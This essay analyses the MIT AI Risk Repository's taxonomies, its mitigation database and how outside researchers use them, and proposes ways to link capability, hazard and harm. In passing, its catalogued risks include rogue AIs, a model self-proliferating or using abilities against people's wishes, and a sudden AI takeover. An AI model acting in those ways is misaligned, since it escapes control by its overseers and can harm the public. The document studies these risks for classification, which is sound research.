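
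The definition of false information (3.1) covers only falsehoods that AI systems spread *inadvertently*, and the experts saw that wording. But the press release describes the risk as "the creation and dissemination of sophisticated false information", which sounds more like a deliberate campaign. A summary by TechTarget, a trade publisher, calls it "large-scale misinformation and manipulation". If the experts also read the label this loosely, the risk's place in the top five partly reflects disinformation, which belongs under 4.1.

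The experts raised other uncertainties in their comments. On unfair discrimination (1.1), one discussed governments that deliberately use biased systems against minorities, and wondered whether this was a different kind of risk. On unequal performance (1.3), another asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI. A biased medical formula might lead to deaths and still be better than the alternative. The definitions don't specify which to count, and the choice matters far more for a forecast than for a catalogue.

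### From risks to mitigations

The AI Risk Mitigation Repository, released in November 2026, contains 2,206 measures for reducing AI risks, taken from 47 frameworks. It replaced a 2025 draft of 831 measures from 13 frameworks, described in *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*. The team kept much of the risk repository's method but changed the categories, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* page.

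| | Risk repository | Mitigation repository |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Frameworks that apply across sectors, from searches and expert suggestions | The same approach, with over 12,000 records screened |
| How the team made the categories | Revised two existing taxonomies | Grouped the measures themselves, then revised the groups with feedback from 45 experts |
| Main classifications | Cause and domain | Domain (what a measure aims to achieve) and instrument (how it creates change) |
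| Who | The entity that causes the risk | The actor who carries out the measure |
| When | Before or after deployment | Stage of the AI system's life |
| Coding | People | A language model, checked against human reviewers |

The team kept the idea of crossing two classifications but used a different pair. It dropped intent, which is sensible because people nearly always take safety measures on purpose. "Domain" now has a second meaning, which is unfortunate because the project began as an attempt to make vocabulary more consistent.

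The team codes the risk that a measure addresses separately from both main axes, using an existing taxonomy that is presumably the Domain Taxonomy. Separate coding makes sense because one measure can address several risks. For example, if a company keeps records of how customers use its model, the records might help it catch a fraudster, trace a cyberattack or notice that the model performs badly for one group. A database that sorted measures by risk would have to list this one several times or hide most of its uses. With separate coding, a user can start from either the measure or the risk.

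*Unmitigated?* (2026) found that 71 of the world's 100 largest companies publicly reported some measure against AI risks, but that they rarely tied a measure to a particular risk. Without that link, outsiders can't judge whether a measure is adequate. Companies that use the voluntary reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, an international initiative, aren't asked to make the link either. The repository team has proposed its own reporting standard, called PRIMER.

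Like the old database, the new one is limited to what authors recommend, which may differ from what organisations do or what works. Outside researchers had already found that the draft's categories, which were drawn from such recommendations, missed many of the responses to real incidents. In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, they assigned 23,994 labels to those responses, and 9,629 of the labels (40%) were for subcategories they had to add.

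### Use outside MIT

Researchers are the clearest outside users, and several have changed the coding rules to suit their purposes. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared the risks in reports by US state committees on AI with those in the repository. It mapped each risk to one or more subdomains, whereas the original coders had to choose just one. This made it possible to compare the share of committee reports that mention a risk with the share of academic sources that do. The paper treated the repository as representative of research on human-computer interaction, though it noted that this isn't the repository's home discipline. It also described the repository as having over 700 risks from 65 documents, which mixes the first edition's entry count with the third edition's document count.

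*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) used the taxonomy to compare the risks that developers list in their models' documentation, the repository's entries, and real incidents. A language model classified each incident three times, and the researchers kept any category that appeared at least twice. This filters out some inconsistent classifications, but not errors that the model repeats every time. *LITMUS* (2026), which matches uses of AI with the risks they raise, took the risks for its experiments from the repository.

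Others have adopted only part of the scheme. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026), a review of AI safety for young people, sorted countermeasures into the 23 subcategories of MIT's draft mitigation taxonomy, but started with a separate list of 84 risks that specifically concern young people. General categories may be too coarse for a specialised field, especially as the repository's selection rules excluded most specialised frameworks.

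Auditors seem less convinced. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* notes that equivalent ideas from different frameworks remain separate entries in the repository. This suits someone studying the history of the literature, but an auditor who wants one test for each risk would first have to merge the duplicates. The Eticas developers see this as a drawback that comes with being comprehensive, and built their own categories for audits.

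There is less evidence of use by governments. NIST has hosted slides based on the taxonomy, and the MIT team reports that the 2026 World Disasters Report and *Time* magazine have used the tracker's results. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that the team and CSET have mapped over 1,000 laws, policies and other governance documents to a set of taxonomies that includes AI risks. These projects help officials find information, but none shows a regulator using the categories to decide what a company must do.

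Copies of the taxonomies outside the repository can also become outdated. The AI Incident Database's version of the Domain Taxonomy still has 23 subdomains, ending with AI welfare (7.5). It lacks the category covering accidents between interacting AI agents that the repository added in April 2025.

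## Whether two axes can hold harm, hazard and capability together

The incident tracker needed an extra scale of harms, and the EU's Code of Practice lists sources of risk separately from the risks themselves. Both choices suggest that classifying risks by cause and domain leaves something out. Three of the repository's frameworks help identify what is missing, because each describes AI risk almost entirely in one way.

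### One framework for each framing

Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022), in *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems*, start from harm, which they define as "the adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world". They reviewed 172 documents, mainly from computing research, and grouped the harms into five themes:

- representational harms, such as an image-tagging system that gives demeaning labels to one group
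- allocative harms, such as a lending system that unfairly refuses loans
- quality-of-service harms, such as a voice assistant that works badly for some accents
- interpersonal harms, such as online stalking
- harms to social systems, such as deeper economic inequality

They considered the alternative of classifying the ways in which systems fail. Such lists help engineers to examine a particular technology, they write, but often do little to predict who will suffer. (The repository dates their paper to 2023, when the conference version appeared.)

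*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) starts from hazards and divides catastrophic risk into four sources: malicious use, AI races, organisational risks and rogue AIs. In an AI race, competitive pressure pushes developers to deploy unsafe systems, even though this benefits nobody. Organisational risks are accidents that happen because AI systems and the organisations that build them are complex. The paper lists sources so that people can act on them before a catastrophe happens.

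*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) starts from what a model can do. The nine dangerous capabilities it lists include those described under subdomain 7.2, such as hacking, persuasion and self-proliferation, as well as long-term planning and building AI systems.

"Model evaluation for extreme risks" defines extreme risks by the scale of harm, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It distinguishes a model's capabilities from its propensity to use them harmfully, and recommends that developers test for both. It leaves out risks that depend mostly on wider social forces, because testing a model reveals little about them. It also leaves out risks from models that do important jobs badly, because other tests for those already exist.

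### The argument for two axes

The case for the repository's design has three premises:

1. Harm, hazard and capability answer different questions, so one database can hold all three without contradiction.
2. A single classification cannot do this, because a list of causes omits the subject of a risk and a list of subjects omits its cause.
3. Every framework finds a place in the two taxonomies, whichever framing its authors use.

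From these it is supposed to follow that the two taxonomies, when crossed, hold the three framings together.

The premise about different questions is the most secure. Shevlane and colleagues make a similar point about regulation. They want tools for assessing both uses and models, because laws such as the EU AI Act single out high-risk uses, but a model with dangerous abilities could do damage in a use that looks harmless. The three questions are not wholly separate, though, because anyone who lists dangerous capabilities already has some hazards and harms in mind. Skill at chess is not among the nine capabilities, presumably because it is hard to see how it could lead to mass harm.

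It is also true that one classification is too few. Knowing an entry's subdomain removes only about a quarter of the uncertainty about its entity, so the causal labels add information. But this doesn't show that two classifications are enough, and covering harm, hazard and capability might well require three.

Slattery and colleagues say the Causal Taxonomy captures the "antecedent conditions" of a risk and the Domain Taxonomy captures "consequent harms". By that description, capability belongs in the Causal Taxonomy, because a system must be able to do something before doing it can cause harm. But the repository puts dangerous capabilities in the Domain Taxonomy.

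### What the coding shows

The premise that every framing finds a place is the easiest to test, because the coders classified all three frameworks.

| | Shelby and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Shevlane and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | Harm | Hazard | Capability |
| Subdomains | 1.1, 1.3, 2.1, 3.1, 4.1, 4.3, 5.1, 5.2, 6.1, 6.6 | 4.1, 4.2, 6.1, 6.4, 6.5, 7.1 | 4.2, 7.2 |
| Entity | Human, AI, other | Human, AI | AI |
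| Intent | All three levels | All three levels | Intentional |
| Timing | Post-deployment, other | All three levels | All three levels |

The database includes all three frameworks, and their entries fall in 15 of the 24 subdomains. Twelve of those 15 contain entries from only one of the frameworks, and the other three contain entries from two. The harm and capability frameworks have no subdomain in common.

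That last result is weaker evidence than it looks, because two subdomains picked at random would have about a one-in-three chance of both falling outside the ten that contain entries from Shelby and colleagues (14/24 × 13/23 ≈ 0.33). Documents about harm don't generally avoid capabilities, either. Of the 12 documents with an entry on unequal performance across groups (1.3), which is close to the quality-of-service theme, three (25%) also have an entry on dangerous capabilities, compared with 26% of all documents. Some documents therefore discuss both, but it is difficult to get from an entry about one to an entry about the other.

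A reader who wants to know how persuasive AI could hurt people might open subdomain 4.1, on disinformation, surveillance and influence. It contains entries from Shelby and colleagues and from Hendrycks and colleagues, but none from Shevlane and colleagues, who list persuasion as one of their nine capabilities. The coders almost certainly put it in 7.2, since the only other subdomain they used for that framework concerns cyberattacks and weapons. The reader therefore finds the harm and the hazard in 4.1, but not the capability behind them, unless they already know to look in domain 7.

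The coders can also leave a capability unrecorded when an author describes its consequences. Chin's framework covers six catastrophic risks and names an AI capability as the hazard in four of them, yet the coders put nothing from it in 7.2. This is probably because Chin goes on to describe what the capability leads to, such as a cyberattack, and the coders chose the subdomain for the attack. Each entry gets only one subdomain, so describing the damage as well as the capability probably keeps an entry out of 7.2, where it would otherwise go.

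The two taxonomies therefore include the harm, hazard and capability framings but do not link them. A reader who finds one will not be led to the others unless there are cross-references.

### Who causes a capability?

The causal taxonomy classifies risks by entity, intent and timing, which are features of events. A burglary, for example, has a burglar, a motive and a date. A capability is more like the strength of the burglar's crowbar, which has no motive and exists before and after the burglary. Asking who caused a capability, with what intent and when may therefore be what philosophers call a *category mistake*, a question asked of the wrong kind of thing.

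An expert who reviewed a draft of the Causal Taxonomy raised a related worry, pointing out that people use guns to kill people but guns are not actors. In response, the team renamed the variable "entity", but this did not remove the problem.

The coding of Shevlane and colleagues shows why this matters. Their paper describes at least three events that a coder could have in mind when labelling a capability:

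| Event | Entity | Intent | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers train a model, which gains a dangerous ability that they did not seek | Human | Unintentional | Pre-deployment |
| Someone uses the ability in an attack | Human | Intentional | Post-deployment |
| The model uses the ability against people's wishes | AI | Intentional | Either |

The coders labelled every entry from this framework as AI and intentional, which matches only the last row. They used these labels even for entries they placed under cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (4.2), although that subdomain's definition is about people *using* AI.

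Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb is to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, *assuming* that someone misuses it or that it is misaligned. The rule is meant to let testers assess a model without knowing which of the two will happen, but anyone assigning the causal labels faces that question again.

The best defense of coding these capabilities as "AI" is that the repository records the wording of its sources. Most entries in the list of capabilities begin "The model can", so the label matches the text. This defense works reasonably well for entity, as long as readers don't take the label as a finding about causes. It is weaker for intent, where the coders could have chosen "Other", because saying what a model can do does not imply that it has a goal.

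The timing variable causes less trouble, since it makes sense to ask when a model acquired an ability. The objection therefore holds mainly for the intent variable, and it helps explain why coders marked 70% of the entries on dangerous capabilities as intentional.

Chin avoids the mistake by assigning intent and entity to a whole scenario. An attack with a biological weapon is intentional and human, even though the hazard is a model's capability. For a sudden AI takeover, Chin leaves intent open, because the AI only has to be competent enough to carry out a catastrophic plan. The repository could partly avoid the mistake by adding a "not applicable" value to the intent variable for entries that describe no event.

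### Causes on both axes

Two axes work best when they can vary independently. In Domain 4 they mostly can't, because the domain's definition nearly determines the entity and the intent. For example, the coders found no unintentional entries under disinformation, surveillance and influence (4.1).

Some domain labels contain a causal label as part of their meaning, so the second label partly repeats the first. Mere correlation between cause and domain would not matter. Tall people tend to be heavier, but doctors still measure height and weight separately.

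A less obvious case is the framework by Hendrycks and colleagues, which matches four sources of risk to four kinds of cause: malicious use is intentional, an AI race is environmental or structural, organisational risks are accidental, and rogue AIs are internal. These causes are nearly the same as Yampolskiy's four columns, from which the team built the Causal Taxonomy, so one might expect the framework to fit the causal axis perfectly.

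The Causal Taxonomy has no level for a structural cause. In an AI race, the danger comes from competition between companies, each of which may be acting sensibly given what its rivals do. The coders never chose "Other" as the entity for this framework, so if they classified the race by cause at all, they attributed it to humans or to AI. Only the domain label, competitive dynamics (6.4), shows that the risk is structural. A researcher studying structural causes across all seven domains would therefore have no causal label to select.

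Overlapping categories are acceptable when the taxonomies are used to search the literature, because a finding aid need not be a causal model. A library, for example, may list a book on naval warfare under both ships and war. But this defence, like that of the single-cause rule, does not work when the taxonomies are used to decide where to intervene.

Slattery and colleagues nevertheless suggest that regulators could use the labels this way, addressing the 37% of risks attributed to human decisions through training requirements and the 42% attributed to AI through technical standards. The advice is sound only if the labels identify real causes. In the biased hiring example, whether the regulator would require training for the engineers or set a standard for the software would depend on a source's choice of words.

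### No link between the steps

The repository also has no field that connects a capability to the hazard it creates, or a hazard to the harm that follows. This is the most serious of the three objections if the aim is to hold the three framings together. Better labels would fix the other two, which concern labels that fit badly, but would still leave no place to record these connections.

A reader interested in AI and biological weapons could filter for both 4.2 and 7.2, but the filter would have to return entries in *either* subdomain, because each entry has only one. Each subdomain holds roughly 75 entries, so the reader would get a list of about 150, with more than 5,000 possible pairings of an attack with a capability (75 × 75). Searching for "biological" would shorten the list a great deal, but the reader would still have to work out which capability makes which attack possible.

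Readers cannot filter by the harm itself, because the Domain Taxonomy has no category for illness or death. At best, they can use filters to bring hazard and capability into one list, and must then connect the two themselves.

Some authors explain how one step leads to another, but the repository's extraction form has no field for the order in which things happen. Hendrycks and colleagues show how small examples of each risk could escalate into catastrophe, and Chin draws a flowchart for each of the six risks. At best, the order appears in a description, where readers can find it but can't filter by it. A defender could reply that many sources never connect the steps, so a faithful copy can't either, which is fair for a bare list of capabilities.

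### Chains in safety engineering

Safety engineers routinely record the steps separately. ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, distinguishes a hazard, a hazardous situation and a harm. In a pump that delivers drugs into a patient's vein, the electricity is a hazard. If worn insulation leaves the casing live and a nurse touches it, the nurse's exposure to the electricity is a hazardous situation. The harm is the resulting burn or cardiac arrest.

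With the steps separated, analysts can estimate the probability of harm in two parts:

P(harm) = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that the hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that it then leads to harm. Suppose a nurse touches a live casing once in 10,000 uses, and one such contact in 100 causes an injury. The probability of injury is then one in a million per use. Better insulation reduces P₁, while a lower voltage reduces P₂.

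Chin uses a similar chain of hazard, event and consequence for AI. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the hazard is a model with the relevant capabilities, the event is the release of an agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin doesn't estimate probabilities, and admits that the choice of which source of risk to call the hazard is partly subjective. Capability is a reasonable choice, since it is a *potential* source of harm in the ordinary sense.

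### The pathogen example as a chain

This table reworks the example of the person who uses an AI model to make a virus spread more easily. It separates capability from hazard, whereas Chin would treat the capability as the hazard.

| Step | What happens | Causal labels | What could break the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The model can give working guidance | Human, unintentional, pre-deployment | Developers remove the ability or withhold the model |
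| Hazard | Someone who wants to spread disease can use the model | Human, intentional, post-deployment | The developer checks users, or the model refuses |
| Event | That person releases the virus | Human, intentional, post-deployment | Suppliers control materials, or police intervene |
| Harm | People fall ill and die | None of its own, since it follows from the release | Doctors detect the outbreak early and treat patients |

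The most obvious gain is that one record now holds all three descriptions of the danger, so a reader who starts from either the model's ability or the deaths can find the other.

The chain also solves the problem of who causes a capability, because each causal label describes a particular event rather than the whole risk. The developers produced this ability unintentionally when they trained the model, and another person later used it intentionally, so both labels are correct.

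Disagreements also become easier to locate. Chin reports that researchers disagree about how much language models alone help people develop biological weapons. One review found little evidence that publicly available models significantly increased the danger, while another study found that more recent ones could give significant guidance to motivated people. The two sides disagree about how much the capability adds to the hazard, but they could agree about every later step, including how deadly an outbreak would be.

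### What a chain costs

Coders currently choose four labels for each entry. A chain with four steps would need four descriptions and, if every step had its own entity, intent and timing, up to 12 causal labels. Coders would probably find it harder to agree on 12 labels than on four, and a mistake about one step could lead to mistakes about later steps.

Speculation is a bigger problem than effort. Coders could fill in the capability step from the list by Shevlane and colleagues but would often have to leave the others blank, whereas a typical entry from Shelby and colleagues would give them the harm but not the capability. With those blanks left in place, the chain often wouldn't link a capability to a harm, but filling them in would mean inventing scenarios and breaking the repository's rule of keeping to what the source presents. Chin faced this choice when analysing a sudden AI takeover,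 and took the steps from a work of fiction because people who warn about such a takeover seldom explain how it would happen.

The number of possible chains also grows quickly, because one capability can contribute to many hazards and each hazard can lead to several harms. A scenario may need several capabilities at once, and the nine that Shevlane and colleagues list make 36 possible pairs and 84 possible groups of three. Chin gives one scenario for each risk and says that it does not represent the range of ways the risk could unfold. One scenario per risk is acceptable in a paper about six risks, but a database would need a rule for deciding which chains to include.

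Some risks don't form a chain. For environmental damage, Chin finds no single event between the energy-hungry data centre and the harm, because emissions build up continuously. For international conflict, the event "could be triggered by any event", which gives the reader almost no information. The harms that Shelby and colleagues describe are also hard to arrange in a chain, because they arise from design decisions, social norms and power inequalities that affect one another. Leveson, whose objection to single causes also applies to the Causal Taxonomy, has criticised chains of events on similar grounds.

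The chain is therefore a good tool for a company or regulator that wants to study a few severe risks closely. It would work much less well for a catalogue of 1,725 entries, because most of the effort would go into guessing what the sources left out.

### Layers, and a cheaper addition

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) separate the steps differently. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, they propose evaluating an AI system at three layers: its capabilities, its interaction with people, and its effects on wider systems such as the economy or the news media.

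They argue that misinformation needs testing at all three layers. A capability test can show how often a model makes false statements, but only a study of people using the model can show whether they believe those statements. Whether the public then loses trust in the news has to be studied at the systemic layer, because no experiment on a single user could show it. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), a paper on disagreement among people who label data, says that capability tests give early warnings but are not by themselves sufficient evidence of real-world harm.

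Unlike chains, which organise events, layers organise evidence. In the pathogen example, a developer could test whether the model answers laboratory questions correctly. Researchers could then study whether people perform a harmless laboratory task better with the model's help than without it. For the systemic layer, they could examine how well hospitals would cope with an outbreak. This involves less speculation than a chain because nobody has to invent a story that connects the three results. However, the layers don't show how likely one result is to lead to another.

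Their "capability" also covers more than dangerous abilities. The layer covers a system's technical components, including its outputs and training data, so it would include a tendency to make mistakes. The repository's coders placed this framework in 15 subdomains, but not in 7.2.

The repository could borrow the idea without adopting the whole scheme. One extra field could record whether an entry describes a capability, a hazard or a harm. At two minutes each, one coder could label the 1,506 entries that already have a domain in about 50 hours, and a second coder could label a sample to measure agreement. Some entries would be hard to classify. "AI-enabled bioweapons", for instance, might refer to the weapon or to the deaths it causes, so coders would need to be able to choose more than one label.

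This field would let a reader find all entries about capabilities, including any the coders placed under cyberattacks and weapons (4.2). It would not link those capabilities to particular harms, but the team could add an optional list of related entries and fill it in only where the source makes the connection, as Chin does. This would avoid speculation, though most entries would probably have no links.
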